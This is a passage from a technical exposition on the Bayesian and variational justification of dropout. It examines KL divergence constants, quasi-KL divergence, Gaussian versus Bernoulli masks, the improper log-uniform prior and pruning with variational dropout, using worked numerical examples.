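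A small error in the value can come with a large error in the gradient. When m is exactly zero, the two components coincide and the true divergence is higher than the formula by H(p), or 0.33 nats at p = 0.9. This excess disappears once m is a few multiples of σ from zero. The exact divergence therefore has a very narrow peak at zero, and minimising it pushes tiny weights away from zero, whereas the L2 penalty pulls them towards it. At σ = 10⁻⁶, the peak's slope is negligible beyond about 20σ from zero. If a layer's weights are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 0.05, about one in 3,000 is closer than that. A smaller σ leaves fewer exceptions, so the KL condition also holds for dropconnect, except for weights at or extremely near zero. Under dropout, the same exception applies to whole rows, such as those that training has driven to zero.

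### The price of a small σ

Although the second term of the approximation does not affect training, it can be enormous. For a row of 100 weights with σ = 10⁻⁶ and a standard normal prior, it is

50 × (10⁻¹² − 1 + 27.63) ≈ 1,332 nats

If each trained weight in the row is 0.1, then ‖m‖² = 1, and at p = 0.9 the part of the row's KL divergence that depends on m is 0.45 nats. Every tenfold reduction in σ adds 230 nats to that divergence.

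| σ | Constant for a row of 100 weights (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 641 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,332 |
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ (rounding error in double precision) | 3,554 |
| 10⁻³³ | 7,549 |

The ELBO subtracts this constant for every row, so the ELBO falls to minus infinity as σ goes to zero. It remains a valid lower bound on the log evidence for any positive σ, but when σ is very small the bound is too loose to be informative.

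Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that the divergence goes to infinity as σ approaches zero, but they argue that machine precision limits how small σ can be. They set it to the smallest step of the number format, for example 10⁻³³, which makes log σ about −76, a finite constant that does not affect the optimisation. Rounding removes noise of this size during a forward pass, so sampling from the narrow normals is the same in practice as applying ordinary dropout masks.

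This justifies the sampling and the gradient, but it makes the value of the bound depend on the number format. According to the table, moving the trained weights from double precision to a format with a step of 10⁻³³ would lower the ELBO by about 4,000 nats per row without changing the predictions.

In *Deep Insights*, Gal trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units on 5,000 points. With τ = 50, the ELBO per training point was between about −21,900 and −21,500, while the log-likelihood per test point was between −2.6 and −1.0. Each network has about 3.1 million weights, so the ELBO is roughly −34 nats per weight. The constant would have about the same value if l were near 1 and σ were near the rounding error of double precision, which suggests that the constant makes up nearly all of the reported ELBO.

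In other uses σ cannot be ignored. Ishibashi and Hino decide when to stop labelling new training data by comparing the dropout distribution before and after each addition. Their upper bound on the KL divergence between the two is proportional to 1/σ². If the trained weights move by a total squared distance of 0.01 at p = 0.9, the bound is 45 nats for σ = 0.01 and 4.5 billion nats for σ = 10⁻⁶. Their stopping rule divides by the value from an early step, which removes much of this dependence, but the divergence itself has no meaning without a chosen σ.

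### A prior on a grid

Instead of widening q, one can make the prior discrete. In *Deep Insights*, Gal restricts the weights to the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent and gives each possible row w a prior probability proportional to exp(−l²‖w‖²/2). Both distributions now put their mass on points, so if m lies on the grid the KL divergence is an ordinary sum:

KL(q‖prior) = (p l²/2)‖m‖² − H(p) + log Z

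Here Z is the constant that makes the prior probabilities add up to 1. It does not depend on m, so the first term again gives the L2 penalty, this time without an approximation about overlap.

Gal presents this as a tighter bound, because no term depends on σ. But log Z depends on the spacing of the grid. If neighbouring values of each weight are Δ apart, then for a fine grid

log Z ≈ (K/2) log(2π/l²) − K log Δ

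and this also goes to infinity as the grid becomes finer. For the row of 100 weights with l = 1 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, log Z is about 1,473 nats, which is 142 more than the constant for narrow normals with σ = 10⁻⁶. The grid gives a tighter bound only if its spacing is more than about four times σ.

The grid makes it easier to see where the large constant comes from. A prior spread over a fine grid gives each point a tiny probability, while q puts all its mass on two of them. The divergence measures the information needed to pick out those points, and specifying 100 weights to six decimal places takes a lot of information. A posterior approximation with a realistic width would specify the weights less exactly, so most of the constant would disappear.

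Gradient descent has to move m continuously, but the formula holds only when m is on the grid, where derivatives are undefined. Gal's thesis therefore relaxes the problem by embedding the weights in a continuous space for the optimisation. Hron and colleagues point out that the thesis does not specify this "continuous relaxation". One could define it as whichever relaxation satisfies the KL condition, but that risks circularity, since the derivation is supposed to establish that condition.

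### The quasi-KL divergence

Hron and colleagues replaced these arguments with a limit. Their Theorem 4 covers any q that puts its mass on a finite set of points, or on a countable set that stays within a bounded region. The points must have rational coordinates, which is true of every number in a computer, and the prior needs a continuous density. One can then either add normal noise to q and let its variance shrink, or put both distributions on a grid and let the spacing shrink. In both cases the KL divergence goes to infinity, but after subtraction of a suitable constant it converges to the same limit:

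quasi-KL(q‖prior) = average under q of [log q(w) − log p(w)]

Here q(w) is now the probability of a point and p(w) is the prior's density at that point, so the expression only resembles the definition of the KL divergence. For noise of variance σ² in K dimensions, the subtracted constant is −(K/2) log(2πeσ²). It doesn't depend on m or the prior, so it stays the same throughout training.

For a dropout row with a Gaussian prior, the limit is

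quasi-KL = (p l²/2)‖m‖² + (K/2) log(2π/l²) − H(p)

In the example of 100 weights, the subtracted constant accounts for 1,240 of the 1,332 nats. The remaining 92 come from the normalising constant of the prior and stay in the quasi-KL divergence. (The proposition as printed in *KL condition* gives 1,240 for the whole constant, because the proof leaves out the prior's normalising constant. The slip has no effect on the gradient.)

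Theorem 4 requires neither a large K nor a normally distributed m. It holds in one dimension, so it covers dropconnect directly. It also removes the circularity, because the limit is defined without reference to the KL condition and satisfies it. For fixed l, τ and p, this justifies treating the L2 penalty for Bernoulli masks as the gradient of a well-defined objective.

The values of a sequence of objectives can converge without their minimisers converging to the minimiser of the limit. Hron and colleagues note that this does not affect Bernoulli dropout, because the objective that people minimise in practice already has the same gradients as the limit.

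Theorem 5 extends the noise argument to distributions that spread over a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface in weight space, as happens when one Gaussian mask entry multiplies a whole row. Only the directions in which q has no width contribute to the divergent constant, and a line in 100 dimensions has 99 of them. The grid has no equally simple result, because the constant would also depend on how the line is tilted relative to the grid.

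To test whether the quasi-KL divergence gives sensible answers, Hron and colleagues used it to approximate a full normal distribution by one confined to a lower-dimensional surface through its centre. They proved that minimising it gives principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which a distribution varies most. Suppose the target has variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the approximation q has to lie on a line. On either axis, q can match the target's shape along the line exactly. The quasi-KL divergence is then 0.92 for the wide axis and 1.61 for the narrow one, so the best q lies on the wide axis and has variance 4.

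The example is reassuring about where q ends up, but less so about uncertainty, because the best q still has no variance in the discarded direction, where the target has variance 1. Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to a network's posterior. They mention Wasserstein distances, which measure how far mass has to move to turn one distribution into another, as a proper but more computationally demanding alternative for singular distributions.

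### What the repaired objective bounds

Unlike the KL divergence, the quasi-KL divergence can be negative, because a density can be larger than 1. Replacing the KL term with it gives the repaired objective

average under q of log p(D|w) − quasi-KL(q‖prior)

and the earlier identity survives in the form

log p(D) = repaired objective + quasi-KL(q‖posterior)

If the last term is negative, the repaired objective is above the log evidence.

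Hron and colleagues show what it does bound. Let S be the set of points on which q puts its mass. For dropout, these are all the weight settings that the masks can produce from the trained weights. Z_PS is the sum of the target's density over S. When the target is the posterior before division by the evidence, this means

Z_PS = sum over w in S of p(D|w) p(w)

The repaired objective is never larger than log Z_PS. The evidence is the integral of the same product over all weights, and neither Z_PS nor the evidence bounds the other. Z_PS also depends on the units of the weights. Measuring every weight in units ten times larger multiplies the prior density at each point by ten per weight, which raises log Z_PS by 2.3 nats per weight and leaves the evidence unchanged.

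None of this affects the trained weights while the model is fixed. It matters when someone uses the objective to choose the model, for example by picking the l or τ that gives the highest objective value. A model with a single weight shows how badly choosing l this way can fail. The model has one observation, y = 3, equal to the weight plus noise of variance 1, and p = 0.9. For each l, the table gives the trained weight that maximises the repaired objective, the objective's value at that weight and the true log evidence.

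| Length-scale l | Best m | Repaired objective | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.67 | −3.45 | −2.52 |
| 1 | 1.50 | −3.99 | −3.52 |
| 10 | 0.03 | −3.67 | −5.38 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | −1.41 | −5.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.000003 | 0.89 | −5.42 |

The evidence is highest near l = 0.35, where the prior is wide enough to allow a weight near 3. The repaired objective, however, grows without limit as l increases. It passes the log evidence before l = 10, and by l = 1,000 the trained weight has shrunk almost to zero and the observation has almost no effect on the model. This happens because the term (K/2) log(2π/l²) falls as the prior concentrates around zero. Once m is also close to zero, only a bounded loss of fit offsets the resulting gain in the objective.

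Keeping a positive σ does not prevent the collapse. Gal describes in *Deep Insights* how, for any fixed dataset, a small enough σ makes the ELBO highest at a very large l, where the network predicts the mean of the data for every input. In the row of 100 weights with σ = 10⁻⁶, setting m to zero and raising l to 10⁶ makes the prior as narrow as q and removes essentially all of the 1,332 nats of KL divergence. With 1,000 examples, τ = 4.5 and targets of variance 1, predicting the mean instead of fitting every target perfectly lowers the log likelihood by 2,250 nats. Two such rows would more than offset this, because removing their KL divergence raises the ELBO by about 2,664 nats.

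Gal proposed the discretised prior partly to solve this problem, but it allows the same collapse. As l grows, the prior concentrates on the grid point at zero, and if m is also zero, the divergence goes to zero. The bound on that model's evidence is valid and tight, but the model is useless. Hron and colleagues warn of this kind of bias in general terms, saying that hyperparameter estimates could drift towards regions where the variational family performs best.

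Choosing τ by maximising the objective is more promising, because the quasi-KL divergence from q to the prior does not contain τ. In the one-weight model with l fixed at 1, the evidence is highest at a noise variance of 8, and the repaired objective is highest at about 7.1. Gal's experiment with the four-layer networks also gives some support. Among τ = 10, 20 and 50, the ELBO at its best dropout rate was highest, by a small margin, for τ = 10, and the test log-likelihoods for τ = 10 were all better than those for τ = 50. These results may not hold for other models, because the gap between the repaired objective and the log evidence also changes with τ.

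Gal's remedy was to choose l by validation log-likelihood instead of the ELBO. Hron and colleagues suggest that the missing bound may explain why people who use dropout for inference usually have to tune the prior this way, whereas users of sparse Gaussian processes commonly tune theirs by maximising the ELBO.

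## When Gaussian masks match Bernoulli masks

The quasi-KL divergence justifies the L2 penalty for Bernoulli masks, but dropout also works with Gaussian masks. Gal and Ghahramani state that "our results carry to other variants of dropout as well" and list multiplicative Gaussian noise among them. The two kinds of mask are nearly equivalent in their effect on the network, and in one case exactly equivalent, but they lead to different variational objectives. With a Gaussian prior, the divergence for Gaussian masks contains a logarithmic term that the L2 penalty lacks.

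### Matching the mean and variance

When scaled to mean 1, a Bernoulli mask entry is either 0 or 1/p and has variance (1−p)/p. Gaussian dropout draws each entry from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance α, so setting α = (1−p)/p gives both masks the same mean and variance. This gives α = 1 for p = 0.5, 0.25 for p = 0.8 and 0.11 for p = 0.9.

For a linear model with squared error, nothing else about the mask matters on average. If the inputs are x_i, the trained weights m_i and the target y, then

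average of (y − ŷ)² = (y − Σ x_i m_i)² + α Σ x_i² m_i²

The mask entries are independent with mean 1, so the cross terms average to zero and no moment above the second appears in the expected loss. Two masks with the same mean and variance therefore give the same expected loss, expected gradient and best weights.

The first output of the earlier two-by-two layer, with input (1, 2) and weights 2 and 3, is 8 without masks. At p = 0.5, the four scaled Bernoulli masks give 0, 4, 12 and 16. For a target of 7, the squared errors are 49, 9, 25 and 81, which average 41. The formula also gives 1 + 40 = 41 for Gaussian masks.

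The second term of the formula penalises squared weights in proportion to the squared inputs. It comes from the likelihood part of the ELBO, so it pulls weights towards zero even when the loss contains no weight decay.

The match stops being exact when the model has a non-linear layer or a loss such as the logistic loss, whose average depends on the whole distribution of the output. Unlike a Bernoulli mask entry, a Gaussian one can be negative, which flips the sign of a unit's contribution. This happens in 16% of draws at α = 1 and in 2.3% at α = 0.25.

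### Why wide layers hide the difference

Suppose a ReLU unit has a single input of 1 with weight 1, and p = 0.5. Under the scaled Bernoulli mask, its output is 0 or 2, with mean 1. Under the Gaussian mask, the value before the ReLU is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which raises the mean output to 1.083.

*Fast dropout training* (Wang and Manning, 2013) argued that this gap closes in larger layers. A unit sums many independently masked inputs, and by the central limit theorem the sum is approximately normal whatever the distribution of each mask entry. If the sum is normal, its mean and variance determine its distribution, so matched masks have the same effect on the unit.

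With 100 inputs of 1 and weights of 0.01, both masks give a mean output of 1 to many decimal places. This is a weak test because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the ReLU almost never sets the sum to zero. A stricter test keeps the noise as large as before. If 55 of the 100 weights are 0.1 and the other 45 are −0.1, the sum again has mean 1 and variance 1. The mean output after the ReLU is then 1.0825 under Bernoulli masks and 1.0833 under Gaussian masks, a gap about 100 times smaller than before.

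The argument holds only if many inputs are active, since an input of zero contributes no noise, and after a ReLU layer a large share of the inputs may be zero. It also requires that no single input dominate the variance. If we add 100 inputs of 1 to the one-input unit above, half with weight 0.01 and half with −0.01, its mean output is about 1.02 under Bernoulli masks and 1.08 under Gaussian masks. The means differ because one of the 101 inputs still supplies nearly all the variance.

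The accuracy of the normal approximation also depends on the keep probability p. At p = 0.5, a Bernoulli mask entry is symmetric about its mean, which makes the approximation unusually good. At p = 0.9, its skewness is −2.67, and a sum of 100 equally weighted terms still has a skewness of −0.27.

### Fast dropout and the correlations it ignores

Wang and Manning used the approximation to speed up training. Their method computes the mean and variance of each unit's input, then either draws one sample from a normal distribution or integrates over it. Integrating gives results like the 1.083 above without sampling. They report an order-of-magnitude speed-up and more stable training. Duvenaud (2013), in *ICML Highlight*, also reports a roughly tenfold speed-up, but only under certain conditions.

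Kingma and colleagues later generalised the sampling version as the local reparameterisation trick. If the weights are independent normal variables, a unit's input is exactly normal, so one can sample that input instead of the weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million. In their implementation, an epoch took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds when they drew separate weights for each example.

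The method draws each output separately, so it ignores the dependence between them. In the two-by-two layer, dropout gives the two outputs a correlation of 0.90. Their sum has a variance of 197 under scaled dropout masks at p = 0.5, but only 105 under separate draws.

Gaussian dropout therefore comes in two forms. One multiplies each unit by a normally distributed mask entry, so all the weights in its row share the same noise. This reproduces the correlation of 0.90 and is the natural match for Bernoulli dropout. The other gives every weight its own noise, so a trained weight m becomes a normal variable with mean m and variance αm². The outputs are then uncorrelated, as in dropconnect. Fast dropout was designed to approximate dropout, but its separate draws match the first two moments of dropconnect.

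In Kingma and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the gradient variance during training was about four to five times higher with row-shared noise than with independent noise. Part of this difference comes from the trained networks, because their gradients also differed with the noise off.

Published comparisons suggest that the choice between Bernoulli and Gaussian masks makes little difference to accuracy. According to Kingma and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues found that a Gaussian mask with the same relative mean and variance "works as well or better". Gal and Ghahramani report that, in the same comparison, the Gaussian mask gave similar results but required more computation. Kingma and colleagues also say that fast dropout performs virtually identically to binary dropout as a regulariser but converges much faster.

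These results describe how the masks affect a trained network. They cannot show which variational objective training minimises, because the KL divergence compares distributions over weights, and very different weight distributions can produce nearly the same outputs.

### The missing logarithm

With independent noise, q for a single weight is normal with mean m and variance αm², and the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/l². Both distributions have a density, so the KL divergence is finite for every m other than zero, with no need for narrow normals or a grid. The standard formula for two normal distributions gives

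KL(q‖prior) = ½[l²(m² + αm²) − 1 − log(αl²m²)]

and separating the parts that contain m gives

KL(q‖prior) = ((1+α)l²/2) m² − log|m| + constant

The first term is an L2 penalty. Since 1 + α = 1/p, its coefficient is l²/(2p), the same as for a Bernoulli mask with entries 0 and 1/p. The coefficients agree because the average negative log of a Gaussian prior depends only on the average squared weight, which is equal under the two masks when their moments match. The term −log|m| has no counterpart in the Bernoulli derivation. Its gradient is −1/m, so minimising it pushes the weight away from zero, more strongly the closer the weight is to zero.

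The table compares the two for a positive weight with p = 0.5 and l = 1, where the L2 penalty is m². A negative gradient means gradient descent increases the weight.

| Trained weight m | Gradient of L2 penalty | Full KL divergence (nats) | Gradient of full KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.707 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.81 | −9.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.11 | −100 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.41 | −1,000 |

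The L2 penalty is lowest at zero, while the full divergence is lowest at |m| = √p/l, where the average squared weight under q equals the prior variance. When |m| is smaller than this, the two gradients point in opposite directions. In the earlier ReLU unit with 100 weights of ±0.1, the mean outputs under the two masks differ by less than 0.001, but the L2 penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a gradient of 0.2, while the full divergence pushes it away from zero with a gradient of 9.8.

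A wider prior makes the mismatch worse. With p = 0.5 and l = 0.01 (the value of l that Gal and Ghahramani used for most of their regression datasets), the full divergence pushes a weight away from zero until its magnitude reaches about 71, unless the fit to the data prevents this.

In practice the data usually do constrain it, and the logarithm then changes some weights much more than others. Consider a linear model with one weight, 100 observations at x = 1, noise variance 1, l = 1 and p = 0.5. If the targets average 3, training with L2 alone gives m = 1.485 and with the full divergence gives m = 1.488, so omitting the logarithm hardly changes this weight. Both values are about half of 3 because the mask noise penalises large weights.

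If the targets average zero, the input doesn't help prediction, and the exact posterior for its weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10. Training with L2 alone sets m to zero. The standard deviation under q is √α|m|, so it is also zero, which leaves no uncertainty about the weight. The logarithm in the full divergence moves the mean slightly away from zero and so keeps some uncertainty. This gives two equally good solutions, m = 0.07 and m = −0.07, each with a standard deviation of 0.07. For a new input of 10, the weight's contribution has a standard deviation of 1.0 under the exact posterior, 0.7 under the full divergence and 0 under L2.

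The full divergence is also harder to optimise. It is infinite at m = 0, so a positive weight can become negative only in a step large enough to jump over zero, even if a negative value would fit the data better.

### A lower bound on the loss

The L2 penalty does have a valid relation to the divergence, though a weak one. Writing v = αl²m² for the variance of q relative to that of the prior, the divergence becomes

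KL(q‖prior) = (l²/2)m² + ½(v − 1 − log v)

The last term is never negative, so (l²/2)m² is at most the KL divergence. McClure and Kriegeskorte use this kind of inequality to get their lower bound on the loss.

Minimising a lower bound on a loss can leave the loss itself large. At p = 0.5 and l = 1, the penalty equals the divergence when m = 1, but at m = 0.01 the penalty is 0.00005 nats and the divergence is 4.11 nats. Training with L2 can keep lowering the bound by shrinking a weight while the loss rises without limit. An upper bound would rule this out, because the loss could never exceed it.

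### Why Bernoulli masks escape

The logarithm comes from the entropy of q. The KL divergence is the average negative log prior minus this entropy, and the first term is the same for matched Gaussian and Bernoulli masks. A Gaussian mask makes the width of q proportional to the size of the weight, so doubling m doubles the width and halves the density, which raises the entropy by log 2, or 0.69 nats. The entropy is therefore log|m| plus a constant, and subtracting it adds a −log|m| term to the KL divergence.

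A Bernoulli mask puts all its mass on two points. Changing m moves one of them but leaves their probabilities at p and 1 − p, so the entropy is H(p) for any nonzero m. The narrow normals that Gal and Ghahramani substitute for the points behave the same way, because their width σ does not change with m. The proposition behind their approximation includes the log of each component's variance, which they could drop as a constant only because the variance does not depend on the trained weights. The same proposition yields the missing logarithm when applied to a single component with variance αm².

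Putting the weights on a grid doesn't remove the entropy's dependence on log|m| either. A normal distribution much wider than the grid spacing covers a number of grid points proportional to its width, so its entropy still grows with log|m|. The discrete prior that works for Bernoulli masks therefore doesn't work for Gaussian masks.

The mismatch with L2 arises because the noise is multiplicative, not because it is Gaussian. If the noise is instead additive Gaussian with a fixed variance σ² for each weight, and the prior is Gaussian, the KL divergence is finite and equals (l²/2)m² plus a constant, which matches L2 exactly. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, lists this noise as another regularisation technique and identifies it with an approximation that Graves used in 2011.

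The same difference appears when the loss has no L2 penalty. Kingma and colleagues interpret dropconnect as variational inference with a uniform prior over the weights and a q with two point masses. For Gaussian masks they need the log-uniform prior, whose density rises fast enough as a weight approaches zero to cancel the logarithm. The two kinds of mask therefore correspond to different priors over the weights, even though they have nearly the same effect in a wide network.

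### Noise shared along a row

When all the weights in a row share one Gaussian mask entry, the random row always lies on the line through the origin and the trained row m. For a row of two or more weights, the KL divergence is then undefined, as it is for point masses, but the quasi-KL divergence of Hron and colleagues still applies. Along the line q is normal with mean ‖m‖ and variance α‖m‖², so

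quasi-KL(q‖prior) = ((1+α)l²/2)‖m‖² − log‖m‖ + constant

For a row with a single weight, this is the same formula as before. For a row with several weights, the shared noise stretches q in only one direction, so the entropy contains a single logarithm, which depends on the row only through its Euclidean norm. Independent noise instead contributes a separate −log|m_j| for every weight.

In a row of 100 weights of 0.1, with p = 0.5 and l = 1, the L2 penalty has a gradient of 0.2 for each weight. The logarithm contributes −0.1 under shared noise and −10 under independent noise. The total is 0.1 under shared noise, a weak pull towards zero, and −9.8 under independent noise, a strong push away from it. Under shared noise, the L2 gradient therefore has the right sign but is twice the total. A single weight can also pass through zero under shared noise, as long as the other weights in the row are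 not all zero.

### Whether the 2015 result carries over

With Gaussian masks, one can still move the noise from the units to the weights, and the masked loss still estimates the expected log-likelihood, but Gal and Ghahramani's treatment of the KL term does not carry over. In a short appendix remark, they present Gaussian noise as an alternative variational distribution and write each random row as m + mσε, where ε is a vector of standard normal variables, but they do not derive a KL term for it. Read entry by entry, the formula also puts independent noise on every weight, whereas dropout applies noise to whole units.

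Gal makes a narrower claim in his thesis. He recovers multiplicative Gaussian noise by changing the mask's distribution, and a footnote credits Kingma and colleagues with reaching the same result in parallel. But he makes the variational interpretation depend on the KL condition, and for Gaussian masks he meets that condition with Kingma and colleagues' log-uniform prior instead of the Gaussian prior he uses for Bernoulli masks.

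With the log-uniform prior, the KL divergence does not depend on the trained weights, so the KL condition holds only if λ is zero. Gaussian dropout with weight decay therefore remains unexplained, since the Gaussian prior gives an extra logarithmic term and the log-uniform prior gives no penalty on the weights.

Working backwards from the penalty shows which prior would fit. For independent noise, the density has to be proportional to

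exp(−l²w²/2) / |w|

The factor 1/|w| adds log|m| to the average negative log prior, which cancels the logarithm from the entropy, and the exponential factor supplies the L2 penalty. The product of the two factors falls off quickly for large weights, but its integral near zero is infinite, so it cannot be normalised. Adding weight decay to Gaussian dropout therefore makes the tails of the log-uniform prior integrable but does not remove the divergence at zero.

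Row-shared noise does give a proper prior when each row has at least two weights. The prior density for a row w of K weights is proportional to exp(−l²‖w‖²/2)/‖w‖, and its integral is finite because there is so little volume near the origin in two or more dimensions. For K = 100 and l = 1, the root-mean-square length of a row is 9.95, compared with 10 under the Gaussian prior. Hron and colleagues' theorem assumes a bounded density, and this one is unbounded at the origin, but the average of log‖w‖ under q is finite and the quasi-KL divergence remains well defined. Its gradient equals that of the L2 penalty, with λ = l²/(2pNτ), as for scaled Bernoulli masks.

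Gal and Ghahramani's extension can therefore be made to work for Gaussian masks on whole units if one accepts the quasi-KL divergence and a slightly different prior. It still fails when a unit feeds only one output, as in the last layer of a network that predicts a single number. Each row of that layer's weight matrix has one weight, so shared and independent noise are the same, and the required prior again cannot be normalised.

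## The log-uniform prior behind Gaussian dropout

Without weight decay, Gaussian dropout maximises an ELBO only if the KL term does not depend on the trained weights, so Kingma and colleagues chose the log-uniform prior. But this prior has infinite total mass, and Hron and colleagues showed that the resulting posterior generally cannot be normalised either.

### A prior that cancels the logarithm

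With independent noise, a random weight is w = mε, where ε is its mask entry, and the entropy of q is log|m| plus the entropy of ε. If the prior density is C/|w|, the negative log prior is

−log p(w) = log|m| + log|ε| − log C

and its log|m| cancels the one from the entropy. This leaves

KL(q‖prior) = average of log|ε| − entropy of ε − log C

which depends on α but not on m. With α fixed, maximising the bound is therefore the same as training with Gaussian dropout.

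Any further factor in the prior would add a term whose average changes with m, so Kingma and colleagues conclude that the log-uniform prior is the only one consistent with dropout. Their argument assumes that the prior stays fixed during training, and later authors avoided the conclusion by dropping that assumption.

Kingma and colleagues also connect the prior with the way computers store numbers. The floating-point format records a sign, some significant digits and an exponent, so it has as many numbers between 1/1024 and 1/512 as between 1 and 2. Numbers with random bit patterns therefore follow a log-uniform distribution over a finite range, and the KL divergence grows with the number of significant digits in a weight. When α is small, the divergence is −½ log α plus a constant, so making the noise ten times smaller relative to the weight adds 2.3 nats, the information in one decimal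 digit. In this reading, Gaussian dropout with a fixed α gives every weight the same number of significant digits, about two if α = 0.0001.

### Learning the noise variance

Since the KL term depends on α, training can adjust α as well as m. Kingma and colleagues call this variational dropout, and it allows a separate α for each layer, unit or weight. The KL term pushes α up, but the likelihood term pushes it down for weights that matter for the predictions. In their experiments, learned noise did at least as well as fixed noise, and small networks learned much less noise than large ones. They capped α at 1, which corresponds to p = 0.5, because large values of α made the gradients very noisy and training got stuck there. Dividing the KL term by three improved the results further, but the resulting objective is no longer the ELBO.

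The local reparameterisation trick, which samples each unit's input instead of its weights, reduces both gradient noise and computation. Ten epochs into training an MNIST network, the gradient variance in the top layer was 49,000 when 1,000 examples shared one draw of the weights, 14,000 when each example had its own draw, and 7,800 with the trick. The trick only changes how training estimates the likelihood term, so it also works with priors other than the log-uniform.

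### Why the posterior cannot be normalised

An improper prior, meaning one with infinite total mass, can still lead to a proper posterior. A flat prior on the mean of normally distributed data is improper, but its infinite mass lies far from the data, where the likelihood is almost zero, and the posterior is a normal distribution. The log-uniform prior has infinite mass close to zero as well as far from it, and the likelihood close to zero is usually positive.

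Hron and colleagues' proof is short. For a model with a single weight w, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the likelihood is positive and continuous at w = 0. Then there is a distance δ within which it stays above some positive number r.
2. The prior mass at distances between η and δ from zero is 2C log(δ/η). Each tenfold reduction in η adds the same amount, 4.6C.
3. The evidence is therefore at least 2rC log(δ/η) for every positive η. This grows without limit as η shrinks, so the evidence is infinite for any positive C.

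Bayes' rule divides by the evidence, which is infinite here, so the posterior does not exist as a probability distribution. With many weights, the same infinite integral appears inside the integral over the others. The usual networks meet the condition in the first step, because setting one weight to zero leaves a network that still gives the data some probability. More data does not make the evidence finite, because the proof only needs the likelihood at w = 0 to be positive. In the earlier linear model with 100 observations averaging 3, that likelihood is e⁻⁴⁵⁰ times its maximum, which is tiny but still positive.

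The variational argument relied on the identity log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖posterior). Here log p(D) is infinite and the ELBO is finite, so the KL divergence from q to the supposed posterior is infinite for every q, and raising the ELBO does not reduce it.

The posterior can also have infinite mass far from zero. Hron and colleagues consider logistic regression with one weight and one observation, x = 1 with label 1. The likelihood is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is above ½ for every positive w. The prior has infinite mass above any positive number k, so its product with the likelihood does too. In regression, a normal likelihood usually prevents this because very large weights fit badly. The likelihood doesn't prevent it when a classifier separates its training examples perfectly, because scaling up the output weights never lowers the likelihood.

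### Cutting off the prior

The prior becomes proper if |w| has to lie between two cut-offs, A and B. Hron and colleagues attribute this truncated prior to *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017), which puts the log-uniform prior on the noise variables instead of the weights. Truncation would be a harmless technicality if the posterior settled down as A went to zero and B to infinity, but in the logistic example it does not. The likelihoods at w and −w add up to 1, which makes the integrals easy, and for small A and large B

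posterior mean ≈ (B − 1.39) / log(B/A)

The limit therefore depends on how fast A shrinks as B grows. Hron and colleagues constructed sequences of cut-offs that send the mean to zero, to any chosen positive constant or to infinity. The table gives a simple example of each, with 5 as the constant.

| Rule for choosing A | Mean at B = 10 | Mean at B = 100 | Mean at B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(B/A) = B³ | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
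| log(B/A) = B/5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| A = 1/B | 1.9 | 10.7 | 72 |

The floating-point reading does not solve the problem, because moving to a larger number format resembles the last rule. With the ranges that Kingma and colleagues give, the posterior mean is 23 for single precision and 134 for double precision. Those ranges, 2⁻⁸ to 2⁸ and 2⁻¹¹ to 2¹¹, seem to use the number of exponent bits as the exponent. Single precision actually reaches about 2¹²⁸, which gives a mean of about 2 × 10³⁶. Ordinary Bayesian inference is still possible with A and B fixed, but the cut-offs are then a substantive assumption that needs justification.

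The effect of the lower cut-off A depends on the weight. In the linear model with targets averaging 3, the posterior stays near 3, with a standard deviation of 0.10, for any A that a computer can represent. If the targets average zero, the standard deviation is 0.046 for A = 10⁻³ and 0.011 for A = 10⁻³⁸. The cut-off therefore has the most influence on weights close to zero, which are the candidates for removal when making a network sparse.

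A normal q does not work with a truncated prior either, because it puts some mass outside the cut-offs, which makes the KL divergence infinite. *BMRS* (2024), a later method for pruning whole structures such as units, keeps the truncated log-uniform prior but pairs it with a truncated log-normal q.

### A penalty without a posterior

Hron and colleagues propose to read the objective as penalised maximum likelihood. Training then chooses a mean m and a variance σ² for each weight, and maximises the expected log-likelihood minus a penalty. They derived an exact formula for the penalty, which depends only on

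u = m²/(2σ²) = 1/(2α)

and increases strictly with u. Its slope is D(√u)/√u, where D is the Dawson function, which standard numerical libraries can compute. The penalty favours small means and large variances, while the likelihood pulls the means towards values that fit the data. This objective is well defined even though the posterior is not, which may explain why the method works in practice.

Under this reading the penalty can have any coefficient, so dividing it by three is acceptable. But the spread of q no longer measures posterior uncertainty, and Hron and colleagues warn that the model may overfit. They compare the method with the Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and can set some exactly to zero without relying on a Bayesian argument.

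### Sparse networks

The best-known application of variational dropout is pruning. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, gave every weight its own α and removed the cap at 1. To control the gradient noise, they trained m and σ instead of m and α. They also fitted a new approximation to the KL term that is accurate for all α. After training, they set to zero every weight with log α above 3, which corresponds to a keep probability below 0.05.

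Their results were among the best of the time. A small fully connected MNIST network kept one weight in 68, and its error rose from 1.64% to 1.92%. The convolutional network LeNet-5 kept one in 280, and its error fell from 0.80% to 0.75%. They reported that a larger network on CIFAR-10 kept one in 48, with its error unchanged at 7.3%. Simple pruning had kept one in 12 on both MNIST networks.

Molchanov and colleagues explain the sparsity as automatic relevance determination, a Bayesian effect in which inference removes inputs or weights that the data do not support. If α is very large, the noise ruins the predictions unless m shrinks quickly enough for αm² to go to zero, in which case the weight's distribution collapses to a point at zero. They found that their method dropped every weight when the training labels were random, whereas networks with ordinary dropout memorised those labels.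 They suggested that the method penalises memorisation, but said this needed more investigation.

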